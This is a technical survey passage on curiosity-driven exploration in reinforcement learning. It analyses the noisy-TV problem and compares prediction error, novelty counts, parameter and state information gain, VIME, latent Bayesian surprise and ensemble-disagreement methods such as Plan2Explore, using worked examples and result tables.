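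*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) later described an agent facing a screen of white noise, whose observations are unpredictable and uninteresting, and an agent that always stays in the dark, whose observations are perfectly regular and just as uninteresting. Rewarding either unpredictability or predictability would therefore favour uninteresting observations.

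Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment. They hadn't seen the problem in their experiments on games, so they built a 3-D maze of nine rooms to produce it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents also given a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

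Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested curiosity about inverse-dynamics features and about random features. The television slowed learning drastically with both, but some agents still reached the goal consistently after enough training. These agents also had a task reward, so the experiment doesn't measure what an agent with curiosity alone would do.

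The absence of the problem in the game experiments is only partly reassuring because, as mentioned above, one curious agent did get stuck on randomness in Montezuma's Revenge. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) also reports natural sources of randomness in Atari games, which have a reputation for being deterministic.

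### Where the noise comes from

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on by pressing a button. In both cases they write the next observation as

$$o' = g(s', a) + \epsilon$$

where $g$ is the part that depends on the next state $s'$ and the action $a$, and $\epsilon$ is noise unrelated to how the environment works. As $\epsilon$ grows, it accounts for more and more of any reward based on prediction error.

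Noise that is always present attracts an agent only if it is stronger in some places than in others. A television in one room attracts the agent because it raises the expected reward only there, whereas camera grain that is equally strong everywhere adds the same amount to the expected reward at every step and gives the agent no reason to prefer one place.

Noise that the agent can trigger may be harder to escape. Mavor-Parker and colleagues built an example in MiniGrid, a set of simple gridworlds. The agent had a "done" action whose only effect was to fill about half of the next observation with random values. The agent could use it anywhere, so it never had to travel to reach the noise, and each step spent exploring meant giving up a step of guaranteed reward.

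Randomness can also affect the agent's own movement. Suppose an agent on ice moves in its chosen direction with probability 1/2 and slides to the left or right of it with probability 1/4 each. The entropy of each step is 1.5 bits, compared with zero on solid ground, so a surprisal maximizer prefers to walk on the ice long after it has learned how slippery the ice is. This case doesn't fit Hou and colleagues' formula well, because the noise changes the state $s'$ itself. The agent needs to know where it has slid to, so it can't safely ignore this noise as it could the picture on a television.

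### What an encoder can filter out

If the agent predicts features $\phi(s)$ instead of the full state, the same identity holds for the features:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(\phi(s) \mid h)] = I(\phi(s);\theta \mid h) + H(\phi(s) \mid h,\theta)$$

An encoder therefore solves the noisy-TV problem if it discards the noise and keeps the information that reveals the environment's rules. But an encoder can never increase the information gain, and if it also discards information about the rules, it removes the agent's incentive to explore.

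Inverse-dynamics features look like a good filter for a television that changes by itself, because its pictures don't help to identify the agent's action.

This argument fails when the agent has a remote control. The inverse model can tell "change the channel" from "do nothing" only if the features show that the picture has changed. Training therefore pushes the encoder to give different pictures different features, and the forward model can't predict which picture will come next. This explains why inverse-dynamics features didn't protect the agent in Burda's maze. They don't help on ice either, because the agent's movement is the best evidence of which action it took, and that movement includes the slip.

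Even when noise is independent of the agent, the filter is less reliable than the argument suggests. Identifying actions doesn't require the encoder to represent the noise, but it doesn't penalize the encoder for doing so. Pathak and colleagues' agent coped well with white noise over 40% of its view. But *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* reports that noise badly hurt an inverse-dynamics agent in a maze where a small screen showed random pixels at every step, whatever the agent did. The agent's exploration stalled when it learned from scratch. A pretrained agent explored somewhat more, but its final policy was still unsatisfactory.

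### When every frame is new

Rewarding novelty avoids the problem in room C, because the agent can count how often it has seen something without predicting anything. In the simplest version, the reward for a state is 1 divided by the number of visits to it. After 1,600 steps the agent has seen each of the 16 pictures about 100 times, so the reward has fallen to about 0.01, although the surprisal is still 4 bits.

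Counting stops working when the noise has too many possible values. A screen of only 100 black or white pixels can show $2^{100}$ different frames, or about $10^{30}$. The agent will almost never see the same frame twice, so nearly every frame has a count of 1 and earns the full reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that counting had reliably avoided noise in MiniGrid but isn't feasible in many environments because they have too many distinct states.

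Random network distillation has a similar weakness, although many researchers expected it to resist noise. Its reward fades only for observations like those it has already learned, and a noisy screen keeps producing new ones. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' test with the "done" action in gridworlds of four and six rooms, noise trapped agents that used this reward but not agents rewarded for disagreement within an ensemble.

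### Recent tests in small mazes

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how much time agents spend in a noisy room of a maze. The maze had four rooms, with the start in the top left and the goal in the bottom right. In the bottom-left room, the agent's state included an extra number, drawn at random at every step. This number was zero in the other rooms.

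The experiment compared two agents. One received a reward for reaching the goal plus a random network distillation bonus. The other was a contrastive goal-reaching agent, which learns to give similar vectors to states that occur close together in time, and then moves towards states whose vectors resemble the goal's. It receives no reward, but it is given the goal state.

| After 300,000 steps | Random network distillation | Contrastive goal-reaching |
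|---|---|---|
| Success without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Loss of success with noise | about 11% | about 8% |
| Cells visited without noise (of 121) | 82% | 90% |
| Cells visited with noise (of 371) | 91% | 36% |

The agent with the novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. This extra time mostly explains the difference in cells visited, because the random number adds 250 cells to the grid and an agent visits more of them just by standing in the noisy room for longer.

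It is less clear how much of this attraction is due to randomness. In a second test, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the random number with an extra dimension that the agent could control but didn't need. The agent with the novelty bonus visited 65% of the cells there, compared with 40% for the goal-reaching agent. Seeking novelty leads an agent to explore irrelevant places even when they contain no noise, which an agent heading for a known goal has less reason to do. The noise also reduced the two agents' task success by similar amounts, so the extra time in the room did little harm in a maze this small.

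Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, used similar contrastive representations to build an intrinsic reward, in a method called C-TeC. It rewards the agent for actions whose future is hard to predict, which sounds like an invitation to watch television. With perfect representations, however, the expected reward for an action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s_f \mid s,a) \parallel p(s_f)\big)$$

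where $s_f$ is a future state from the agent's stored experience. Suppose $s_f$ consists of a place $x$ and a random picture $n$ whose probabilities depend only on the place. The ratio inside the KL divergence is then

$$\frac{p(x \mid s,a)\,p(n \mid x)}{p(x)\,p(n \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid s,a)}{p(x)}$$

so the picture cancels out. Mohamed and colleagues give a matching explanation for learned representations: noise drawn afresh from the same distribution at each step doesn't help to identify which future belongs to which state, so training has no use for it.

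They tested this on a 256 × 256 grid with a region of randomly changing colours, and the agent still visited every cell. That is consistent with the theory, but the test is weak. They didn't show any other method on the same grid, so we don't know whether the noise would have trapped an ordinary curious agent. The agent could also have visited every cell and still spent most of its time in the noisy region.

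Small grids can show that a reward can fail, because one clear failure is enough and the experimenter knows exactly where the noise is. They are much weaker evidence that a reward is safe. In both of these tests, the noise had a simple form and stayed in one part of the maze, whereas in camera images randomness mixes with things the agent needs to see, and an encoder has to separate them.

### Do people watch the noisy TV?

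Researchers have often assumed that people don't have this problem, since people don't choose to watch static. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, using a task that resembles changing channels. Participants saw an image with three buttons below it, each of which led to another image. Six images formed a path to a goal, two were traps that led back towards the start, and 50 made up a random region. One image on the path had a button that led into this region. For images in the region, two of the three buttons led to another random image, and the third always led back to the path.

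Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters arranged for almost every participant to reach the same goal each time, with its value varying between participants. Those who found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep searching for a better one, unlike those who found the 4-franc goal.

The 57 participants in the analysis behaved partly as these incentives would suggest. The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time in the random region. Their searches didn't get noticeably shorter over the last four rounds, although the statistical evidence that they stayed constant is modest. Some members of the 4-franc group also kept returning to the random region, even though they couldn't earn any money by doing so. Confusion about the layout is unlikely to explain this behavior, because in maps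 drawn afterwards, at least 75% of participants got each link on the main path right, and 30 of the 57 reconstructed the whole path.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four models to the participants' choices. Three each added one intrinsic reward, for novelty (how rarely a state had occurred), surprise or information gain, and the fourth had none. The novelty model fitted most participants best, with the information-gain model second. By the last round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% for random guessing. A novelty seeker has a lasting reason to visit the random region because its visits there are spread over 50 images, so each image remains relatively rare.

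An earlier study, *Novelty is not surprise*, also found that novelty explained people's exploration better than surprise or uncertainty. It adds that uncertainty might be a better guide if participants had to produce an accurate map instead of finding a reward. Hou and colleagues, however, base their method on a 2021 finding that people monitor their own learning progress, which would protect them from unlearnable noise.

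The two findings may both be right for different tasks. Modirshanechi and colleagues studied people searching for money, and say it is unclear whether the same motives apply when there is no goal. Their random region also differs from static because each image was distinct and recognizable. They compare it to endless scrolling on social media, where the next video is unpredictable but new. They also caution that their models have about 30 parameters and are better understood as summaries of behaviour than as theories of how people think.

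## Information gain about parameters and about latent states

Expected surprisal is information gain plus noise entropy, so the natural way to fix the noisy-TV problem is to reward only the gain. But researchers use "information gain" for two different quantities. Parameter gain measures how much an observation reveals about the environment's rules, or about the weights of the model that predicts the environment. State gain measures how much it reveals about the current latent state. Both compare the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, and both are also called Bayesian surprise, but in room C they can differ by 4 bits at every step.

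### Gain about the rules

Parameter gain comes from statistics. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, call it Lindley's measure and mention the design of experiments among its uses. Elmoznino and colleagues credit it to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. It is the information-gain term in the earlier split of surprisal, the mutual information between the next state $s$ and the unknown rules $\theta$, given the agent's history $h$:

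$$I(s;\theta \mid h) = H(\theta \mid h) - H(\theta \mid h, s) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid h,s) \parallel p(\theta \mid h)\big)\big]$$

In room B, with the faulty lamp, the first press raises the probability of one wiring from 1/2 to 3/4. If a second press agrees with the first, that probability rises to 9/10, and the KL divergence is 0.10 bits. If the second press contradicts the first, the probability returns to 1/2, and the divergence is 0.21 bits. The agent receives more reward for the contradiction, even though it becomes less certain. Using the KL divergence as the reward therefore rewards any change of belief, and the reward equals the reduction in uncertainty only on average, here 0.14 bits.

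*Novelty or Surprise?* describes a television showing white noise as the usual example of how information gain differs from surprisal. Room C is an example of this, and its parameter gain is zero because the agent already knows the chance of each picture.

An unfamiliar television still attracts the agent for a while. If the agent initially considers every possible set of probabilities for the 16 pictures equally likely, the first viewing gives 0.57 bits of parameter gain. After the agent has seen each picture 100 times, the next viewing gives about 0.007 bits. The reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of viewings.

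That early attraction can lead an agent into danger. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put agents in a small gridworld with solid floor, slippery ice and deadly lava. One agent learned the transition probabilities by counting, and its reward was the expected change in its predictions, which is closely related to parameter gain. It explored more thoroughly than agents rewarded for novelty or empowerment, but it often slipped into the lava while trying to learn exactly how the ice behaved.

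### VIME

An agent with two hypotheses can apply Bayes' rule directly. A neural network has far too many weights for that, so Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate the calculation with a Bayesian neural network. Instead of a single number, each weight $\theta_i$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The method treats the weights as independent of one another. It works as follows:

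1. The agent acts, observes the next state and stores the transition.
2. For that transition alone, the method computes how learning from it would shift the distributions of the weights.
3. The KL divergence of the shifted distributions from the current ones, divided by a typical recent value, becomes a bonus on top of the task reward.
4. At regular intervals, the network trains on random samples of stored transitions.

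Fully optimizing the distributions for every transition would be slow, so Houthooft and colleagues take a single step, scaled by the curvature of the KL divergence. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mu_i$, and $\lambda$ the step size. Leaving out similar terms for the standard deviations, the divergence before rescaling is about

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, g_i^2$$

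Under this formula, the reward for noise can fade with training. A random picture still produces a gradient because the model can't predict it, but training on many pictures narrows the distributions of the weights involved. If each $\sigma_i$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the same gradients give a hundredth of the reward.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three control tasks with rare rewards: driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright, and moving a simulated cheetah forward by five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal. Agents rewarded for the squared prediction error of the same network that VIME uses also did poorly, while VIME agents reached the goal in most cases. Reversing the order of the distributions in the KL divergence made no significant difference, because the two versions give nearly the same value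 when the change is small. These experiments show that parameter gain can drive exploration, but none of them included a noisy TV.

The method takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate update for every transition. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) point out in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* that comparing the weights before and after training on a whole batch doesn't solve this. The comparison gives one number for the batch, so it doesn't show which transitions were informative.

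*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's independent Gaussians with a more flexible distribution over the weights and kept the same policy-learning algorithm. Exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested. The reward therefore also depends partly on how well the network represents uncertainty about its weights. Disagreement within an ensemble approximates parameter gain with less computation, and Elmoznino and colleagues estimate it from the predictions of a sequence model that needs no weight updates.

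Information gain about parameters can also be used with a latent world model. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) applies a method like VIME to a network that predicts latent states, and rewards changes in that network's weights. A reward computed in latent space can therefore measure information gain about either parameters or latent states.

### Gain about the present state

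State gain compares the latent posterior with the latent prior:

$$r_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \parallel p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's memory, $x_t$ is the observation and $z_t$ is the stochastic part of the latent state. Dreamer already computes this divergence for its training loss, so the reward takes almost no extra computation once the observation has arrived. The reward needs no Bayesian network or trial update of the weights.

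*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* relates state gain to the total unpredictability of the observation:

$$H(x \mid h) = I(x;z \mid h) + H(x \mid z,h)$$

The first term on the right is the expected state gain. The second is the randomness that remains in the observation when the latent state is known, and it is not rewarded. Suppose a faulty camera reports correctly on a lamp three times in four, as the witness did on the coin toss. The report has an expected surprisal of 1 bit, but if the latent state represents the lamp itself, the state gain is only 0.19 bits.

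State gain therefore filters out noise in how the state appears to the agent, but not noise in how the state changes. The rules $\theta$ stay fixed, so the agent's uncertainty about them can shrink, but the environment can make the next state uncertain again at every step.

### Two noise tests

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2022) introduces a reward for information gain about latent states. The method trains a latent prior, a latent posterior and a network that reconstructs the next state from the latent variable. The agent's reward is the KL divergence between posterior and prior. In a simulated cheetah task without a task reward, the agent visited about 73% of the regions of the state space, compared with about 60% for both ICM and ensemble disagreement and 49% for VIME.

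Their main noise test used the car in the valley, with a random number added to the state and an extra action that redrew it. In one version the car froze while the agent took this action, and in the other it kept moving without power. The table gives the percentage of 100 regions of the original state space that each agent visited, averaged over eight runs.

| Reward | No noise | Noise, car frozen | Noise, car moving |
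|---|---|---|---|
| State gain (Latent Bayesian Surprise) | 91.8 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| Parameter gain (VIME) | 89.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 90.9 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Prediction error (ICM) | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Random network distillation | 67.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| None (random actions) | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

State gain did best in both noisy versions. Mazzaglia and colleagues conclude that it is strongly robust to noise of the noisy-TV kind, and the results in this environment support that conclusion.

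A second experiment with images of handwritten digits is harder to interpret. An image of a 0 always led to an image of a 1, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Mazzaglia and colleagues compared the rewards for the two transitions. With state gain and ensemble disagreement, the ratio of the rewards ended close to 1, while ICM and random network distillation kept giving the random transition a higher reward. A ratio near 1 means that the two rewards were nearly equal, but both could still be large. If the latent state identified the digit and all eight digits were equally likely, the random transition would carry 3 more bits of information than the predictable one. A ratio near 1 would then mean either that the reward didn't include those bits or that both rewards were so large that 3 bits hardly affected the ratio.

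Tinker and colleagues tested a similar reward, hidden state curiosity, on simulated agents in T-shaped mazes. In one maze, a nearby exit gave a reward of 1, and a distant exit behind an obstacle gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. To create a noisy TV, they made the walls near the worse exit change colour randomly at every step. They trained 360 agents of each type with and without this noise.

Agents with prediction error curiosity chose the better exit significantly less often when the walls changed colour, and some circled in front of the walls. This noise didn't reduce the success of agents with hidden state curiosity. The results were the same in three mazes of increasing size, except that one variant of the prediction-error agent coped with the noise in the middle maze. Tinker and colleagues capped hidden state curiosity at 1 per step, which limits the reward from any noise and may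 explain part of its advantage.

### When the latent state contains the noise

These results don't show that state gain solves the noisy-TV problem in general. In room C, the prior gives each of the 16 pictures a probability of 1/16. If the latent state represents the picture, the posterior gives the one on the screen a probability of 1, so the KL divergence is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits for each new picture. If the encoder drops the picture, the posterior and prior are identical and the reward is zero.

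Tinker and colleagues argue that an agent's prior may predict the noise, so that the observation adds nothing. But a prior can predict only the probability of each picture, not which one will appear, so it matches the posterior only if the posterior doesn't depend on the picture either.

Mazzaglia and colleagues offer a different argument. They write the reward as a difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = H(q,p) - H(q)$$

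The state gain is the cross-entropy $H(q,p)$, which resembles surprisal, minus the posterior entropy $H(q)$, which measures the uncertainty that remains after the observation. Subtracting $H(q)$ helps when the observation leaves the state ambiguous, as with the faulty camera. It does not steer the agent away from random states in general, although it has been interpreted that way. When the observation fully determines the latent state, the expected state gain equals the expected surprisal of that state, and the reward has the same flaw as prediction error. For example, a sharp picture on a random television leaves no uncertainty, so the reward is 4 bits minus 0.

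*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fair die. Before each throw, the agent is uncertain about six equally likely results, and afterwards it knows the result. Each throw therefore yields

$$I(x;z \mid h) = \ln 6 - 0 \approx 1.79 \text{ nats}$$

or 2.58 bits, however often the agent has thrown the die. The parameter gain is zero if the agent knows that the die is fair. The same article suggests that a source of noise should give a high prediction error but little information gain. That holds if the noise stays outside the latent state, whereas the result of the die is part of it.

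Mantiuk and colleagues observed this failure in a DreamerV3 agent that explored gridworlds through partial images. Its reward was the KL divergence between the latent posterior and prior, which worked well in deterministic worlds. In a harmless world with randomly moving walls, the agent fixated on the walls, stayed near its starting area and rarely reached the goal. Its observations varied a lot, but mostly because the walls kept moving.

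Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that, contrary to what theory might suggest, information gain often confuses epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty in practice. A simpler explanation for the Dreamer agent is that the theory concerns information gain about the rules, while this agent's reward measured gain about the state, so even a perfectly trained model would have rewarded it for watching the walls.

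### Why an encoder may leave noise out

State gain can still resist noise if training discourages the encoder from representing the noise. A model with a latent prior and posterior typically minimizes a reconstruction error plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. Every encoded bit that the prior couldn't predict increases the KL term, so the encoder should keep only bits that reduce the reconstruction error enough to offset that increase.

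A simplified calculation shows where the limit lies. Suppose the observation contains Gaussian noise of variance $v$, drawn afresh at each step, and the reconstruction loss is half the squared error. If the latent state keeps $R$ nats of information about the noise, the smallest possible squared error is $v e^{-2R}$. The total loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} v e^{-2R} + \beta R$$

which is lowest at $R = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(v/\beta)$ if $v$ is greater than $\beta$, and at $R = 0$ otherwise. A random number between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. Treating it as Gaussian, a model with $\beta = 1$ drops it, and the noise earns no reward. With $\beta = 0.03$ the model keeps 1.2 nats about every new value, and the agent is rewarded for them at every step. Whether state gain resists the noise then depends on a training setting and on the scale of the observations, neither of which has anything to do with whether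 the noise is worth learning about.

Dreamer only weakly pulls its encoder's posterior towards the prior, and the pull stops when the KL divergence between them falls below 1 nat. The latent state can therefore hold up to 1 nat of noise per step without penalty.

Hidden state curiosity is protected from noise in another way. Tinker and colleagues used $\beta = 0.03$, but they trained their latent state to predict the next observation instead of reconstructing the current one. If a wall changes colour at random, its current colour doesn't help predict the next one, so the encoder isn't trained to record it. This works well against noise that is independent from one step to the next. It would fail for a television that holds each picture for ten steps, because the current picture would usually predict the next observation, so the encoder would learn to record it and each change would again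 be worth 4 bits.

An encoder should not discard the moving walls in Mantiuk's gridworld, because the agent needs to know where they are to get past them. The same is true of an agent's position on ice. Tinker and colleagues leave open how $\beta$, the weight of the curiosity reward and the size of the latent state affect an agent's response to noise.

### Both gains in the four rooms

In the four rooms, the information gain about the latent state depends on whether that state represents the television pictures. The latent state always includes the lamp.

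| Reward | Room A (known buttons) | Room B (unknown wiring) | Room C (random television) | Room D (television with remote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter gain | 0 bits | 1 bit at the first press, then 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| State gain, pictures represented | 0 bits | 1 bit at the first press, then 0 | 4 bits at every step | 0 bits |
| State gain, pictures dropped | 0 bits | 1 bit at the first press, then 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

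If the latent state includes the pictures, state gain matches surprisal in every room. Without the pictures, it matches parameter gain, but only because the lamp in B is reliable. With the faulty lamp, parameter gain fades as the agent becomes sure of the wiring, but average state gain never falls below 0.81 bits, because the agent can't predict when the lamp will malfunction.

### Active inference and the dark room

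State gain isn't just a poor substitute for parameter gain, because an agent that knows the rules may still need to find out what situation it is in. Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, includes both gains. Its agents choose the course of action with the lowest expected free energy $G$, which *Planning and navigation as active inference* divides into three terms:

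$$G = -\underbrace{\text{parameter gain}}_{\text{novelty}} - \underbrace{\text{state gain}}_{\text{salience}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ln P(x)]}_{\text{preferences}}$$

Here $P(x)$ is high for observations the agent prefers, and both gains are expected values. In this theory, "novelty" does not involve counting visits.

*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the two kinds of information gain with a cup of tea. Whether there is milk in the tea is a question about the state, and what milky tea tastes like is a question about the parameters. The paper also compares two gambles. An agent that is certain a gamble pays off half the time has nothing to learn from playing, but if 50% is only its best guess, playing will improve its estimate.

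In their simulations, the random payoff is an observation and not a hidden state, so a gamble with known odds gives no information gain about states. The designer of such a model chooses what counts as a state. A Dreamer model learns this in training, so a random picture may become part of the state or remain only an observation. Tinker and colleagues derive hidden state curiosity from an equation for information gain about a network's weights, replacing the weights with latent states. This leaves the form of the equation unchanged, but the reward is no longer protected against noise that keeps changing the state.

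An agent that only minimizes surprise fails in the opposite way. It would avoid the random television in C but would also never press a button in B, because the first press has an expected surprisal of 1 bit. It would do best in a dark, silent room where nothing happens. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raises this objection against the theory behind active inference, as *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* recounts.

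*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* replies that surprise is always relative to an agent's model, which includes innate expectations such as not going hungry or thirsty. Most agents would therefore find a long stay in a dark room very surprising, though *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find it so.

This reply works by building the agent's preferences into what it expects. Without such preferences, an agent that only minimizes surprise would still stay in the dark room. Expected information gain provides a separate reason to leave. But if the agent counts state gain and its latent state represents television pictures, it will keep getting reward from the random television in C long after it has learned the wiring in B.

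## Disagreement among several latent predictors

Ensemble disagreement approximates parameter gain without VIME's Bayesian network or its trial updates. The agent trains several ordinary predictors of the next latent and assumes that it still has something to learn wherever their predictions differ. The method has four steps:

1. Create several predictors with different random starting weights. Agents built on Dreamer typically use between five and eight.
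2. Train each one on stored transitions to predict the next latent from the current latent state and the action. Some agents give every predictor the same data, and others give each its own random resample.
3. For a latent state and action that the agent is considering, compute all the predictions.
4. Pay the agent the variance of these predictions.

Write $\mu_k(z,a)$ for the $k$-th of $K$ predictions, given latent state $z$ and action $a$, and $\bar\mu(z,a)$ for their average. The reward is

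$$r = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert \mu_k(z,a) - \bar\mu(z,a) \big\rVert^2$$

Some agents divide by $K$ instead, or average over the numbers in the latent, which changes only the scale. The formula doesn't use the next observation, so an agent can compute the reward for an action it hasn't taken.

### Why the predictors come to agree about noise

Suppose a screen has one pixel, which is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. Three predictors have never been trained on it, so their first guesses depend on their initial weights.

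| | Predictions | Disagreement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| After many frames | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |

A predictor trained on squared error to output a single number does best by predicting the average, 0.5. The pixel is always 0 or 1, so every prediction is off by about 0.5 on every frame. But all three predictors make the same error, so their disagreement falls to 1/400 of its starting value, while their squared error stays near 0.25 indefinitely.

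The disagreement shrinks gradually. If each predictor learns the average of its own resample of $n$ frames, the expected variance among their predictions is about $v/n$, where $v$ is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. Over a million frames, the rewards from disagreement add up to less than 4, whereas rewards from squared error would add up to about 250,000.

### From random features to imagined latents

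In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) took the idea from active learning, where the examples chosen for labeling are those on which a committee of classifiers disagrees. They used five predictors, each trained on its own resample of the data. In games, the predictors worked on fixed random features.

Their simplest test used images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough training, disagreement fell almost to zero for both transitions, while prediction error stayed higher for the random one. This is stronger evidence than the reward ratio near 1 in Mazzaglia's similar test, because it shows that the disagreement reward became small for both transitions.

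Pathak and colleagues also used the maze in which Burda's group had placed a television with a remote control. Rewarding disagreement worked about as well as rewarding prediction error without the television and better with it. It also worked better in Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action half the time. Rewarding the variance of the predictors' errors worked much worse than rewarding the variance of their predictions. For example, two predictors that guess 0.4 and 0.6 when the answer is 0.5 make errors of the same size, although they disagree.

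A real robot arm trained to seek disagreement among its predictors touched objects it had not encountered before in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error. The comparison between the two trained agents doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the disagreement agent adjusted its actions by following the gradient of its reward, while the prediction-error agent learned by trial and error.

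Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, derived a similar reward directly from parameter gain. Their method, MAX, compares whole predicted distributions $p_k$ instead of averages:

$$u(s,a) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total uncertainty again leaves the information gain, in this case about which predictor is right. This gain is too hard to compute for continuous states, so Shyam and colleagues replaced it with a related measure that has an exact formula for Gaussian predictions.

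Comparing the predictors' full distributions can reveal uncertainty that comparing their averages misses. Suppose half the predictors expect a lamp to be at half brightness, and the other half give equal chances to off and fully on. They all predict the same average brightness, so the variance between their averages is zero. But one look at the lamp would show which half is right, so $u$ is 1 bit.

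MAX plans its exploration by simulating sequences of actions, with a randomly chosen predictor supplying each next state, and searching for sequences with high disagreement among the predictors. In a chain of 50 states, where "left" and "right" were swapped in about half the states, MAX had tried every transition after about 15 episodes. Two methods that found new transitions only by chance had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes.

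Large ensembles take a lot of compute when every member is a full model of the environment. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) trained MAX and similar methods with 32 predictors each, and notes that a robot's vision model may need a whole graphics processor. The paper's own reward, which doesn't need an ensemble, did better than the ensemble methods when those had only a few members.

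### Plan2Explore

Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) reduces this computation by training only one world model. Its ensemble consists of five small networks that take the model's latent state and an action and predict the encoder's features for the next image, a vector of 1,024 numbers. Sekar's group also tried predicting the deterministic part of the latent state, the stochastic part, or both, but the encoder features worked best.

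The reward in imagined rollouts is the variance of the five predictions, so the agent can plan a route to an unvisited place where those predictions differ.

Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on simulated control tasks, with camera images as its only input. In the zero-shot test, each agent explored for 3.5 million steps without a task reward, and a policy then learned the task entirely inside the resulting model. In the few-shot test, the agent explored for a million steps and then had 150,000 steps with the task reward. The table gives average scores out of a possible 1,000.

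| Agent | Zero-shot (20 tasks) | Few-shot (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Curiosity about prediction errors | 489 | 538 |
| Random exploration | 342 | 155 |
| Disagreement without long-range planning | not run on all tasks | 259 |
| MAX, adapted to images | not run on all tasks | 210 |
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore came fairly close to Dreamer, and it beat Dreamer on a hopping task in both tests. But among the agents without a task reward, it had the best zero-shot score on only 10 of the 20 tasks. The prediction-error agent scored best on six, including making a four-legged robot walk, where it scored 368 against 183. Random exploration scored best on the other four, including all three tasks of spinning or turning an object with a finger.

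The few-shot scores suggest that planning mattered more than the choice of reward. The agent that used disagreement but couldn't plan more than one step beyond its stored experience scored 385 points less than Plan2Explore. The prediction-error agent, which planned in imagination as Plan2Explore does, scored only 106 points less than Plan2Explore. MAX was designed for low-dimensional states, so its low score with images is weak evidence of how well it does on the problems it was built for.

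Each experiment had only three runs, and none of the tasks included a noisy television. The results support using Plan2Explore to collect data for a world model, but they don't show that it is robust to noise.

*DreamerV3-XP* (2025) trains the ensemble to predict task rewards instead of latents, and gives the agent a mixture of the task reward and the ensemble's disagreement. This directs exploration towards places that may matter for the task, but the method can't be used without one.

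*EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses "disagreement" for a different quantity, the variance among several samples from one stochastic world model. This variance includes aleatoric uncertainty, because samples from even a perfect model differ whenever the outcome is random.

### Disagreement in the four rooms

Let the features have one number for each possible outcome, as in the earlier squared-error calculation. Suppose the ensemble is large, and half its members predict one of the two possible wirings in room B while the other half predict the other. The variances in the table use $K$ as the divisor.

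| Reward | Room A (known buttons) | Room B (unknown wiring) | Room C (random television) | Room D (television with remote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0 | ½ at the first press, then 0 | 15/16 at every step | 0 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | ½ at the first press, then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MAX's measure $u$ | 0 bits | 1 bit at the first press, then 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Variance of samples from one model | 0 | ½ at the first press, then 0 | 15/16 at every step | 0 |

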